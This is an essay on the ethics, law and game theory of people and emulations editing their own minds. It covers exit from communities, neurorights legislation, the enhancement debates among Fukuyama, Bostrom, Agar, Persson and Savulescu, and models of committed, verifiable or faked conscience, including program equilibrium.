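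People can't create worlds, so in practice Nozick proposes many communities that they can found, join and leave. A community may have strict rules about property, prayer or diet that a state could not justify imposing on everyone, because its members have agreed to live there. A central authority prevents communities from attacking each other and protects each person's right to leave. Nobody has to know in advance which way of life is best, because people can try different communities and abandon the ones they dislike. Nozick calls this process a filter, in contrast to designing a single ideal society.

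This arrangement suits a society of self-modifiers well. One town could ban all value edits, another could share memories, and a third could allow bliss on weekdays only. Newcomers could see how each had turned out, and a mistake in one town would not ruin the others. Communities would still compete, since the town that limited bliss would still have to sell services such as translation to others.

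### Members who cannot want to leave

The filter works only if people who dislike a community want to leave it. A founder who is losing members could improve the town or offer an edit that makes people content to stay. If enough of them accept the edit, even a miserable town can pass Nozick's test of stability, because nobody there can imagine anywhere they would rather be. Open towns would lose members to closed ones and never get them back. The filter would then favour the communities best at keeping people.

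Nozick saw a version of this problem. In his thought experiment, no one may describe a world in a way that guarantees its inhabitants will want to live in it. That rule is easy to impose on imaginary worlds, but a founder who could make emulations to order could break it in practice.

Nozick thinks a free system would allow someone to sell himself into slavery, so it is hard to see how he could object to someone who chooses to edit out her own wish to leave. But he also says that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for another. By that standard, Ruth may give up her wish to leave, but her town may not remove that wish from her or her children.

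One possible safeguard is guaranteed contact with outsiders. Nozick says that children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, although their community may very much want to prevent it. For example, a visitor could come every year, describe the neighbouring towns and offer free transport. This would help someone who didn't know she could leave, but someone who had lost the wish to leave would still stay.

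Another safeguard is a waiting period before any such edit. Suppose Ruth must ask for it three times, six months apart. If she wants it only in bad weeks, and each request date has a one-in-ten chance of falling in one, the chance that she asks all three times is one in a thousand. If she has a settled wish and a nine-in-ten chance of asking each time, the chance is about 73 percent. The rule therefore separates moods from settled wishes quite well, as long as her neighbours don't spend the year persuading her. She could reduce that risk by spending the waiting period in another town.

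A minimum age would protect children in a similar way, as long as nobody had already shaped their wishes. That condition is hard to judge even without editing, as an American case shows. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, worried that such a child might lose the chance to choose a different life, and thought the Court should have asked the children what they wanted.

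Neither rule protects a member whom the founder creates as an adult without any wish to leave. She has no earlier self to ask, and if the founder had designed her differently, someone else might have existed in her place. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. A law could extend this right to every new mind by requiring that it be able to form a wish to leave after learning about other places. The law would not require that wish from the start, which would be unreasonable, since most parents hope their children will love their home.

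Someone would have to check that people's wish to leave had not been blocked. Inspectors who could read minds might find such a block, but they would also see much that was none of their business, and love or faith can keep a person at home just as firmly. Inspecting the edits on sale and the designs founders use for new minds would be less intrusive, and would still leave Ruth free to love her town so much that she never leaves. But the safeguard prohibits at least one kind of change and gives a central authority the power to look for it. Nozick's framework already needs such an authority to protect the right to leave. A liberal who accepts this safeguard can say that it protects people's freedom to choose, but she can no longer say that every adult may change her mind in any way she likes.

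### What the law already protects

Legislators and judges have begun to protect minds from other people, but have done much less to protect the freedom to alter one's own. Some lawyers think existing rights to freedom of thought provide both protections. UNESCO's bioethics committee evidently disagreed, since its report (UNESCO, 2021) has a section headed "Freedom of thought is not cognitive liberty". Borbón and Muñoz (2024), in *El neuroderecho a la libertad cognitiva*, describe cognitive liberty as an emerging right and note that people still dispute the content and legal relevance of "neurorights" in general.

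In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, through an amendment passed by its Congress. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislation to set conditions and restrictions on the use of technology on people, and to give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. A later Congress could therefore use the amendment to justify limits on what Chileans do to their own brains.

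The first important case concerned a headset that records the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought one from the American company Emotiv and objected to how it stored his data. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data. The judges rejected the company's use of anonymised recordings for research without the user's specific consent, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

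American states have mostly treated this as a consumer privacy issue. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's change effective from July 2026. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, warns against monitoring employees' brains for productivity, and advises against non-therapeutic use by children.

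Drug policy comes closest to legally protecting changes to one's own mind. Oregon's voters approved a scheme in 2020 that lets adults take psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, under supervision and without a diagnosis. New Mexico passed a narrower medical programme in 2025 for conditions such as severe depression.

| Measure | Does it protect the mind from others? | Does it protect the freedom to alter oneself? |
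|---|---|---|
| US appeals court ruling on forced medication, 1984 | Yes, for people awaiting trial | No |
| Chile's amendment, 2021 | Yes | No, and it allows restrictions |
| Chile's Emotiv ruling, 2023 | Yes, for recorded brain data | No |
| Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut privacy laws | Yes, for neural data | No |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Yes, but it is not binding | Only partly, through informed consent |
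| Oregon's psilocybin scheme, 2020 | No | Yes, for one supervised drug |
| New Mexico's psilocybin programme, 2025 | No | Only for patients with certain conditions |

The psilocybin schemes are permissions that legislators can withdraw, so they fall well short of the right that Sententia and Boire want. The privacy laws are more secure politically, because people who disagree about which states of mind are worth having can still agree that a company shouldn't sell recordings of their brains. But these laws could make it harder to protect people's right to leave a community, because an inspector checking whether someone's wish to leave had been blocked would need to read the kind of information they are meant to keep private.

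## The case for forbidding some changes or requiring others

A liberal who would ban edits that remove the wish to leave a community already accepts one limit on what adults may do to their own minds. Some writers want much broader limits and would forbid radical changes, because they think equal rights and peace depend on people staying roughly alike. Others would promote or even require moral improvement, because they fear that a few people with bad motives and powerful technology could kill everyone else.

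### Equal rights and a shared nature

In *Transhumanism* (2004), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equality might be the first thing lost if people modify themselves. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, he left out women and black people. Advanced societies slowly accepted that every human is entitled to legal and political equality. Fukuyama thinks this depends on believing that all people share an essence that matters far more than their differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people change that essence, they may claim greater rights than those they leave behind. He also asks whether everyone else would then have to follow. He worries especially about people in poor countries, who probably couldn't pay for the changes.

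Fukuyama adds that people's good traits depend on their bad ones. In his view, people who never felt jealous would never feel love, and people without aggression couldn't defend themselves, so changing one trait would change others in ways nobody can predict. This is a good reason to test edits carefully, but he gives no evidence that the links are as tight as he says. Some people are hardly ever jealous and seem to love their partners as much as anyone.

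Bostrom (*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, 2005) replies that people don't have to lose respect when others gain it. Western societies gave full moral status to men without property, then to women and non-white people, and could extend it to people with greatly enhanced abilities. He distinguishes dignity as a basic right to respect from dignity as excellence, which people already have to very different degrees, and thinks an enhanced person could have both. He suggests that people today might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, because they read, fill in tax forms and live three times as long.

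Bostrom's history is less reassuring than he suggests. Women and black people had always had the abilities that supposedly justified other people's rights, and their supporters could point this out. Ruth couldn't claim to have the same abilities as someone a thousand times more intelligent. But if, as Fukuyama says, the human essence already matters more than differences in intelligence, it isn't clear why a larger difference should end equality. He would have to say what the essence is, and in an earlier book he called it only "Factor X". If it includes feeling, reasoning and caring about others, Ruth could learn Finnish without changing it, but she might damage it by deleting her conscience.

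### A treaty to protect the species

Fukuyama calls for humility, while *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposes a treaty under which member countries would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with one deliberately given genetic changes that its descendants would inherit. Annas and colleagues argue that a decision to alter the species concerns everyone, so no scientist or company has the right to make it alone. A ban would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead, since they would first have to persuade the world to change the law.

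They most fear war between human types. They expect the new type to regard ordinary people as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter, and think ordinary people might attack first to prevent this. They therefore call experiments that could alter the species potential weapons of mass destruction.

Bostrom answers that societies already contain many groups that could destroy others. The tallest 90 percent of people could kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent this, and they work without everyone being equally strong or clever. He also expects a continuous range of people with different modifications rather than two species. That seems even more likely if adults can choose their own changes and revise them later.

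Tall people are a convenient example, however, because they feel no special loyalty to each other. Members of a superorganism would die for one another, and people could edit similar loyalty into a sect or an army. Laws might still restrain such groups, but Bostrom's comparison gives little reason to expect it.

The treaty would not apply to Ruth, who is an adult changing only herself. It would fit emulations better, at least in spirit, because an emulation who edited her values and then copied herself would have made both a clone and an inheritable change.

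### Moderate and radical enhancement

In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar wants people to enhance themselves, but only moderately. He defines moderate enhancement as improvement to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Radical enhancement goes far beyond those levels. Agar thinks many objections to enhancement are really objections to too much of it.

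Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) distinguishes an ability's value for getting results from its value in itself. It contrasts an objective ideal, by which a larger improvement is always worth more, with an anthropocentric one, which judges improvements by human standards. If Ruth became as good as the best living translator, she would enjoy Finnish novels more. If she could translate a library in a second, she would produce far more, but novels might interest her very little.

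She could also edit herself to find novels interesting again, so the argument is partly about whether she would still be the same person. Agar thinks too much enhancement would undermine identity. He admits that his boundary is vague, but it also shifts, because what is "currently possible" changes as people enhance themselves. If each generation improved an ability by 5 percent over the last, the ability would more than double in fifteen generations, even though each step was moderate at the time. To prevent this, Agar would need to fix the standard at a particular date, and people born centuries later might wonder why that date should bind them.

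Radical enhancement might also create what Agar calls post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than people. He argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* that such beings are possible and that people should avoid any action that risks creating them. If people may test medicines on rats because rats have a lower status, post-persons might be entitled to treat people the same way.

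Buchanan doubts that post-persons are possible because he regards personhood as a threshold. Any being that reaches it has full moral status, and greater intelligence doesn't raise that status, much as people in many countries get one vote at eighteen and no more as they age. Agar replies that if status depends on mental abilities, beings below a threshold can't properly describe what lies above it. A mouse can't conceive of personhood, so people's inability to conceive of a higher status doesn't show that there isn't one.

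It is hard to see how anyone could settle this, but for the people left behind it may matter less than what their more powerful neighbours want. Buchanan may be right that they have equal status, but a cruel post-person might still kill them, and a kind one might protect them even if she had a right to sacrifice them. Bostrom himself says that anyone who set out to create a being capable of taking over the planet would have a duty to ensure that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies.

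### Why a few people might be enough

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think ordinary people may soon be dangerous enough to justify something similar. For most of history, people could affect only their immediate surroundings. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states became able to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to gain comparable power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or attacks on computer systems.

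Persson and Savulescu also argue that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released a modified virus in the major airports could kill as many people as the campaign saved, and much sooner. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. The worst case, which they call Ultimate Harm, would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody could do as much good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

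The third step is that people's inherited morality is too narrow for such power. It developed in small groups, and people still tend to reserve much of their altruism and sense of justice for their own group. Persson and Savulescu cite the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. They think a single outbreak of violence could now kill everyone, though they accept Steven Pinker's point that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. Moral education hasn't kept pace with this power, partly because people often know what is right and don't do it.

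They conclude that people should urgently look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside education. In an earlier paper they said that such treatments should be compulsory if they are safe and effective. They admit that no such treatment is close to being ready.

The philosopher John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, disputes the second step. He points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an aircraft with 290 people aboard. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save those people only because someone else was trying to kill them. They are right that chances to save so many people are rare, but we can't infer from this how often attacks would succeed. Defenders outnumber attackers and can prepare, and a vaccine developed once can protect people for generations.

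### Eight thousand people without a conscience

Persson and Savulescu are mostly concerned with the motives people already have. If people could edit their own minds, some might remove the motives that now restrain them. If one person in a million deleted their conscience, that would be 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

Most of them would probably have ordinary reasons. A driver who had killed a child might want the guilt to stop, or a negotiator might want to be tougher. But suppose one in a thousand of them, or eight people, also wants to cause a catastrophe and has the means to try. If each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 percent (1 − 0.99⁸) in one year and about 55 percent over ten. These figures are invented, but they show why a change could matter to everyone even if very few people choose it.

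On the other hand, psychologists' estimates suggest that about one adult in a hundred already has strong psychopathic traits. That is tens of millions of people, so 8,000 more would hardly be noticeable. Self-modifiers might be more dangerous individually, because many people who lack a conscience today are impulsive and get caught, while self-modifiers could delete their conscience and also give themselves patience and a knowledge of virology.

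Harris also objects that moral improvement would only reduce such dangers. If a treatment or a ban prevented 99 percent of the deletions, 80 people would still make them. Moral improvement would not help against mistakes either. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a "global village" will have its village idiots and that one could be too many. If one well-meaning person in a million made a disastrous error with a home laboratory, that would be another 8,000 people.

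For this reason Harris puts more trust in science, education and greater intelligence, and says that delaying them would cause deaths. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that cognitive enhancement could allow humanity to survive. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that a delay would hold back moral enhancement, since researchers need cognitive ability to develop it. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting such a delay and say that people can pursue both kinds of improvement.

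### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection comes from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that doing what you must is not virtuous. A treatment that makes it impossible to act wrongly also takes away the choice to act well, which he values perhaps more than life.

Persson and Savulescu answer him with a dilemma. If people can be free even when their actions are fully determined, then they remain free when a treatment determines them to do what they think is right. If freedom requires that their actions aren't fully determined, then no treatment can work perfectly on free people, and they can still do wrong. In either case, they say, an improved person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and we don't think a kind woman is a robot because she finds it impossible to torture a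 child.

This is a good answer for treatments that strengthen people's own motives. It works less well for the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks those that would lead to atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend it, arguing that it would protect the victims and leave people free in most matters. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything that removes the choice to try to be good can count as moral enhancement. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, William Simkulet would call forcing people to act as a virtuous person would "moral compulsion". That may be the right term, but the people saved by the compulsion might not object to it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks critics still have to explain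 why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the good that moral behavior would bring.

In a society of self-modifiers, Harris's argument also has the awkward consequence of supporting a ban on deleting one's conscience. The person he wants to protect can see what is right and do it. Someone who deletes her conscience gives up part of that ability, so she may still be free to do wrong but no longer able to do right. A ban would restrict her choices now but preserve the kind of choice Harris cares about most. He might still oppose it, but he would need a reason other than the value of moral choice.

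### Who would choose the required traits

*Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2014) argues that if people are morally deficient, any compulsory programme they design will share their defects. It adds that changing people first would be reckless, because no one would yet have agreed on the principles.

This needn't be fatal, because imperfect people have often improved their laws. But they managed this because some of them disagreed with the existing rules. A single compulsory edit could remove that disagreement, so Sandberg's objection to central decisions fully applies to it.

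Persson and Savulescu would start with altruism and a sense of justice, which sound uncontroversial. They accept that strengthening these would weaken family ties where those ties lead to nepotism. If Ruth pays for her brother's children's music lessons while children across town have no shoes, some officials would call that love, while others would call it unjust favouritism and adjust her mind to reduce it. Harris has a similar worry about reducing hostile emotions, since people ought to feel a strong aversion to someone who tortures those they love. He doubts that a treatment could remove only the aversions people shouldn't have.

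People would find it easier to agree on a minimum. A law could forbid people to remove their reluctance to kill without requiring anyone to become kinder, and many people who disagreed about how generous Ruth should be could support it. But even a minimum would have hard cases. Some people suffer crippling guilt over things that were not their fault, and a doctor who reduced it would have to judge how much guilt a decent person needs.

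### Bans on changes that nobody can see

Annas and colleagues call enforcement perhaps the most difficult part of their proposed treaty, but inspectors could at least detect what it covers, since embryos need laboratories and a pregnancy usually ends with a child. A ban on mind editing could be harder to enforce, because someone who edited her mind at home might look exactly as she did before.

A test to find people without a conscience would have to be extraordinarily accurate. In a population of eight billion, a test that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about eight million innocent people to find 8,000 without a conscience. About 999 of every 1,000 suspects would be innocent, and each would have to prove that they could still feel guilt. Officials could instead control the sale of editing tools, but the tools would also have legitimate uses, and copying software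 might be easier than building a laboratory.

Governments may not want to enforce a ban anyway. Gregory Stock, a defender of genetic modification, objects that every country would have an economic incentive to break the treaty Annas and colleagues propose and capture the market, an objection they mention themselves. Countries also struggle to agree when incentives are weaker. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend talks on a treaty against human cloning, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Hardly any government wanted people to clone children, but governments disagreed about cloning embryos for medicine.

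But a ban can be worth having even if it works imperfectly. Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, notes that some countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, yet few people conclude that anyone should be free to publish the plans and sell the materials. He thinks restraint becomes more plausible as more countries agree to and enforce it. A ban on mental edits could be harder to enforce, though, because it might have to cover eight billion people. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large facilities, so inspectors have relatively few places to watch.

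Governments would probably enforce some bans more willingly than others. Each would be tempted to permit radical gains in intelligence for fear that other countries would overtake it. But if a country let its citizens delete their consciences, its own people would be the first to suffer from the resulting fraud and violence, so it would have good reason to enforce a ban even if its neighbours didn't. It would still be tempted to exempt soldiers and interrogators.

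## Whether people who can change their motives can still be trusted

People who could delete their conscience could also strengthen it. Suppose Ruth could make herself feel unbearable guilt whenever she cheated a client, and could prove that she had made this change. Clients might then trust her more than they can trust anyone today. But if she could undo the change later, the proof would give them little reason to trust her. Nobody can make such edits yet, but economists have studied a version of the problem since the 1980s by asking which motives people would choose if they could.

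### Why a selfish person might want a conscience

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people need to trust each other, someone gains a great deal if others know she blushes when she lies. Frank models deals that fail because people can't commit to something they won't want to do when the time comes. If Ruth needs a partner to run an office in Helsinki and can't check his accounts, she won't hire someone who would steal whenever it was safe. A man who cared only about money might therefore earn more of it if he had a conscience and Ruth knew about it.

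Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) turned this idea into a method. In their model, people act on their preferences but are scored by what they gain, regardless of what they want. The preferences that bring the largest gains then become more common. In nature, preferences take generations to spread this way, but among people who could edit their minds, they could spread in an afternoon as people copied the motives of whoever was doing best.

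Suppose Ruth and a colleague, Aino, share a job, and each can do her part properly (cooperate) or leave most of it to the other (defect). Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs look like these:

| | Aino cooperates | Aino defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3 each | Ruth 0, Aino 5 |
| Ruth defects | Ruth 5, Aino 0 | 1 each |

If Ruth cares only about these payoffs, she defects whatever she expects Aino to do, because defecting gets her 5 instead of 3 if Aino cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Aino defects. Aino reasons the same way, so they get 1 each. Now suppose Ruth gives herself a conscience, so that exploiting someone who cooperates makes her feel guilt that lowers her payoff by 3. Exploiting Aino is then worth only 2 to her, so she would rather cooperate and get 3. She still defects against a defector, because she feels no guilt about that. If both women have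 this conscience and know it, they can both cooperate and get the full 3 each, since neither has exploited the other and so neither feels guilt. They could also both defect if each expected the other to, so it helps if they can talk first.

### When faking pays

Ruth would do better still if she could seem to have a conscience without having one. Suppose everyone else has a real conscience, and each person she deals with has probability p of spotting the fake and defecting against her. She gets 1 when they spot her and 5 when they don't, so on average she gets p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. An honest person gets 3, so Ruth does better by faking only if p is below one half.

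The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If exploiting a cooperator brought 21 instead of 5, faking would be more profitable than honesty unless people spotted it more than nine times in ten. The conscience would also have to be stronger, because guilt worth 3 doesn't deter someone who can get more than 6 by cheating. False suspicions matter less. If they spoiled one honest deal in ten, so that both sides defected, honest people would average 2.8 and the original threshold would rise only to 55 percent.

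In psychologists' experiments, people who judge strangers by their manner alone catch just under half of the lies they hear. At that rate, visible signs such as blushing are not quite enough to keep strangers honest. This may be one reason people ask for references.

If nobody can see anyone's motives at all, cooperation breaks down. Suppose two strangers each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0, but guilt reduces the 5 to 2 for a defector with a conscience. Let q be the share of people with a conscience. If they cooperate and everyone else defects, a person with a conscience expects 3q from cooperating with a stranger and 1 + q from defecting. She therefore cooperates only if q is at least one half. But people without a conscience then get 1 + 4q on average, which is more than her 3q, so more and more people will delete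 their consciences. Once q falls below one half, everyone defects and gets 1.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) proved more general results about people who meet at random in pairs. When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, so mutual defection could not last in Ruth's dilemma. If preferences are hidden, an outcome is stable only if each person does what gives her the highest payoff given what others do, which in the dilemma means that both defect.

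They also found that revealing people's preferences only occasionally can be enough to destabilize a bad outcome, as long as the preferences are revealed completely. Suppose nearly everyone defects, but in one meeting in ten, both people can read each other's minds perfectly. A few people with a conscience could cooperate when a reading revealed them to each other, and defect the rest of the time. Their average payoff would be 1.2 with each other and 1 with everyone else, so they would slowly spread. Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that this doesn't work if the signal is almost uninformative, however often people receive it. If one person in a hundred has a conscience, and a test for it is right 51 percent of the time, about 99 of every 100 people who pass will be fakers. A society that wanted more trust would probably do better with a few reliable inspections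 than with constant unreliable ones.

### Which motives people would choose

In *Mental equilibrium and strategic emotions*, Winter, Méndez Naya and García Jurado (2017) model people who choose their own emotional states. Each player's state determines what she wants, and she then acts on it. In a "mental equilibrium", nobody could have done better materially by choosing a different state. An earlier version, *Mental Equilibrium and Rational Emotions* (Winter, Garcia-Jurado and Mendez-Naya, 2012), suggests that people already do something like this. A passenger whose flight is cancelled may stay calm if he sees everyone else leaving quietly. If he meets an acquaintance who got another flight by being very assertive, he will probably become genuinely angry at the desk.

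A prisoner's dilemma has two mental equilibria, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. Winter and colleagues show that cooperation requires reciprocal motives, meaning that each player wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Altruism doesn't work because it isn't reciprocal. Suppose Ruth has no special guilt but values every unit Aino gets at 0.7 of a unit of her own. If Aino cooperates, Ruth cooperates too, because 3 each is worth 5.1 to her and exploiting Aino is worth 5. But if Aino defects, Ruth still cooperates, because 0 for herself and 5 for Aino is worth 3.5 to her, while 1 each is worth 1.7. Aino can therefore get 5 every time by defecting, so she has no reason to acquire a conscience. A dislike of unequal outcomes could support cooperation in this dilemma, but Winter and colleagues construct another dilemma where it fails because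 cheating a cooperator makes the two incomes equal.

Persson and Savulescu propose improving people morally by strengthening their altruism and sense of justice. If a programme strengthened only altruism, anyone who avoided it could exploit those who took part. Strengthening people's sense of justice would do more to sustain trust.

People who could choose their motives would not necessarily choose well. When players don't randomise, any outcome of a two-person game can be a mental equilibrium, as long as each person gets at least what she could secure for herself whatever the other did. In larger groups that need voluntary contributions, Winter and colleagues find that either nobody contributes or a fairly large number do. But if two people can change their emotional states together, mutual cooperation is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that remains an equilibrium.

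*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* offers a reason why someone might want a general conscience rather than a separate rule for each kind of deal. If complexity is a disadvantage and people face only one situation, selection favours a simple fixed action. If they face many situations and each special rule adds enough of a disadvantage, caring about others can be stable, since one motive covers every situation. Ruth deals with clients, neighbours and her brother's children, so a single conscience might serve her better than forty rules. An emulation that could easily store and apply a million rules would have less need of a general conscience.

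In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove more generally that in almost every game, and for almost any way of distorting a player's motives, some amount of distortion raises her real payoff. A small distortion moves her only slightly away from her best choice, so it does little direct harm to her payoff. But it can change what other players do enough to leave her better off overall.

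Suppose Ruth and a rival each sell translations, and the price of a page is 120 minus the total number of pages they sell. If they have no costs, each sells 40 pages at a price of 40 and earns 1,600. Ruth edits herself to enjoy each page as much as if it paid 3 more. If her rival still sold 40 pages, she would sell 41.5 and earn about 2 less than before. But her rival sees how keen she is and cuts back to 39 pages, so Ruth sells 42 and earns 1,638.

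Her rival can make the same kind of edit. If both choose the love of work that earns them the most given the other's choice, each sells 48 pages and earns only 1,152. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that people would choose to be trustworthy. Open minds could just as easily lead them into another race like the one for weekends. They could start it without editing themselves, because Heifetz and colleagues show that people can get the same advantage by hiring someone with different preferences to act for them.

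Their proof assumes that players see each other's motives perfectly, can adjust their actions by small amounts, and don't randomise, so it doesn't cover Ruth's dilemma with Aino, where each has only two options. For cases where players see motives imperfectly, Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which distorted motives survive, but no general proof.

### Agents that can read each other's code

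Emulations and other software might be able to inspect each other far more thoroughly than people can. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two players who each submit a computer program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other's code. Suppose Aino and Ruth both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both players get a payoff of 3. If Ruth submitted anything else, Aino's program would defect and Ruth would get at most 1. Ruth therefore has no reason to switch, even though they play only once and neither has a conscience.

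The same method can hold people to very unequal agreements. Tennenholtz proves that suitable programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by each choosing for herself, possibly at random, as long as each gets at least the amount the others could hold her down to. In the dilemma, this minimum is 1. The programs could therefore have Ruth always cooperate and Aino cooperate only 40 percent of the time, which gives Ruth 1.2 and Aino 4.2. Ruth would dislike this, but she would get at most 1 if she changed her program.

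Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since one extra space would end the cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed agents that can cooperate even if their code differs. The basic kind cooperates if it can prove that the other agent will cooperate with it. Two such agents can cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. Here, a proof that both agents cooperate would make both of them cooperate, since each acts on such a proof. The agents can therefore find the proof, and they never cooperate with an agent that defects against them.

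Agents can also simulate each other. If each simulated the other before acting, the simulations would never end, so Caspar Oesterheld (2019) gave his program a small chance of cooperating without simulating anything. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes programs that achieve a wider range of outcomes than his. But without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

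Tennenholtz's example program is a few lines long, but an emulated brain would be enormous, and nobody would have designed it for others to read. Ruth could let a short program hold the money and carry out the deal, but then her clients would be trusting the program and would still know little about Ruth.

### Editing after the inspection

In Tennenholtz's model, the computer runs exactly the program that the other player's program has read. But a person whose mind has been inspected can edit it again before she acts. Suppose Ruth can lend her partner 10, which he will turn into 30, and he promises to return 15. He gains by giving himself a conscience before the loan, because otherwise she won't lend, but once he has the 30, he gains by deleting his conscience so that he will keep all the money.

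Winter and colleagues consider what happens if motives have to be worth choosing again at every stage. In games where people take turns and see every earlier move, the only possible outcomes are then the ones ordinary selfish players would reach. Ruth, for example, foresees the deletion and keeps her 10. Cooperation can survive when people act at the same time, as in the dilemma with Aino, but only if neither player can edit herself between seeing the other's motives and acting.

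This reasoning assumes the partner keeps choosing his motives for material gain. But if his conscience is real, he may not want to delete it. Suppose keeping Ruth's money would make him feel guilt as bad as losing 20. By his present values, keeping all 30 is then worth 10, and returning 15 is worth 15. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent judges the future by its present values, so it would keep the conscience and repay her. Their hedonistic agent would delete the conscience, because it would then enjoy the whole 30 without guilt. Caring about Ruth's money being safe and caring only about not feeling guilty lead to much the same behaviour until someone can delete guilt. After that, an inspector would have to find out which motive the partner has.

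A sincere conscience can also fail because of something outside the mind. Before his inspection, the partner could pay a clinic to remove the conscience by force a week later, or give an old copy of himself control of the bank account. The cause could also be a sensible precaution, such as the "safety pacts" Bostrom suggests in a note, which let trusted others reverse a change that the earlier self would have rejected. Such a pact would protect the partner from drift, but if he signed it while he was still selfish, his friends might undo the change that persuaded Ruth to lend.

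Repeated inspection helps only if inspectors come often enough to keep up with the speed of editing. Suppose a cheat needs to switch off his conscience for an hour. An inspector who comes at random, once a week on average, will catch him about 0.6 percent of the time. To catch him more than half the time, she would have to come more often than every 87 minutes on average, which few people would tolerate. But if deleting a conscience took a month and left visible traces throughout, weekly random visits would miss only about one deletion in seventy. Slowing down edits to motives could therefore do more for trust than employing many inspectors. An unalterable record of edits would also help, since a lender could check whether anything relevant had changed without seeing the rest of the borrower's mind.

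People already cooperate without reading each other's minds when they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that after each job Ruth and Aino have a probability d of another, and that neither will cooperate again once the other has cheated. If Ruth cheats, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later job. Her average, weighting each job by its chance of happening, is 5 − 4d, compared with 3 if both keep cooperating. This is the formula for faking with d in place of p, so cheating earns her less than cooperating when the chance of another job is above one half. This works even if Ruth has no conscience, as long as she wants money next year as well as this year. Contract law can also deter her, whatever she has come to want. Verified motives would therefore matter most in dealings that are secret, very large or unlikely to be repeated.

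### Alliances that nobody can leave

An irreversible edit needs only one inspection, provided the inspector can rule out clinics, copies and other ways around it. Bostrom thinks verifiable commitments could keep eudaemonic agents safe in a winning alliance. These commitments would be irreversible, and he suggests that advanced agents might make them through mind-scanning and control over their own motives. Today's allies may desert when the other side starts to win, and everyone knows this. If nobody could desert, rival coalitions in a war over resources would compete for people who had not yet joined one, and eudaemonic agents could demand protection as a condition of joining.

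He thinks the winning alliance would amount to a singleton, because it could enforce basic laws on all its members. But he regards war as a wasteful and risky way to create one, and would prefer people to agree to form one directly.

If Ruth makes herself permanently loyal before the others do, she can no longer offer her loyalty in exchange for theirs. The members could avoid this with edits that took effect only when everyone's did, much like Tennenholtz's matching programs. They would also have to decide what to be loyal to. A leader might change, and if two factions read an ambiguous constitution differently, each would be permanently committed to its own reading. If the members were loyal to each other, a split would leave each of them loyal to people on both sides.

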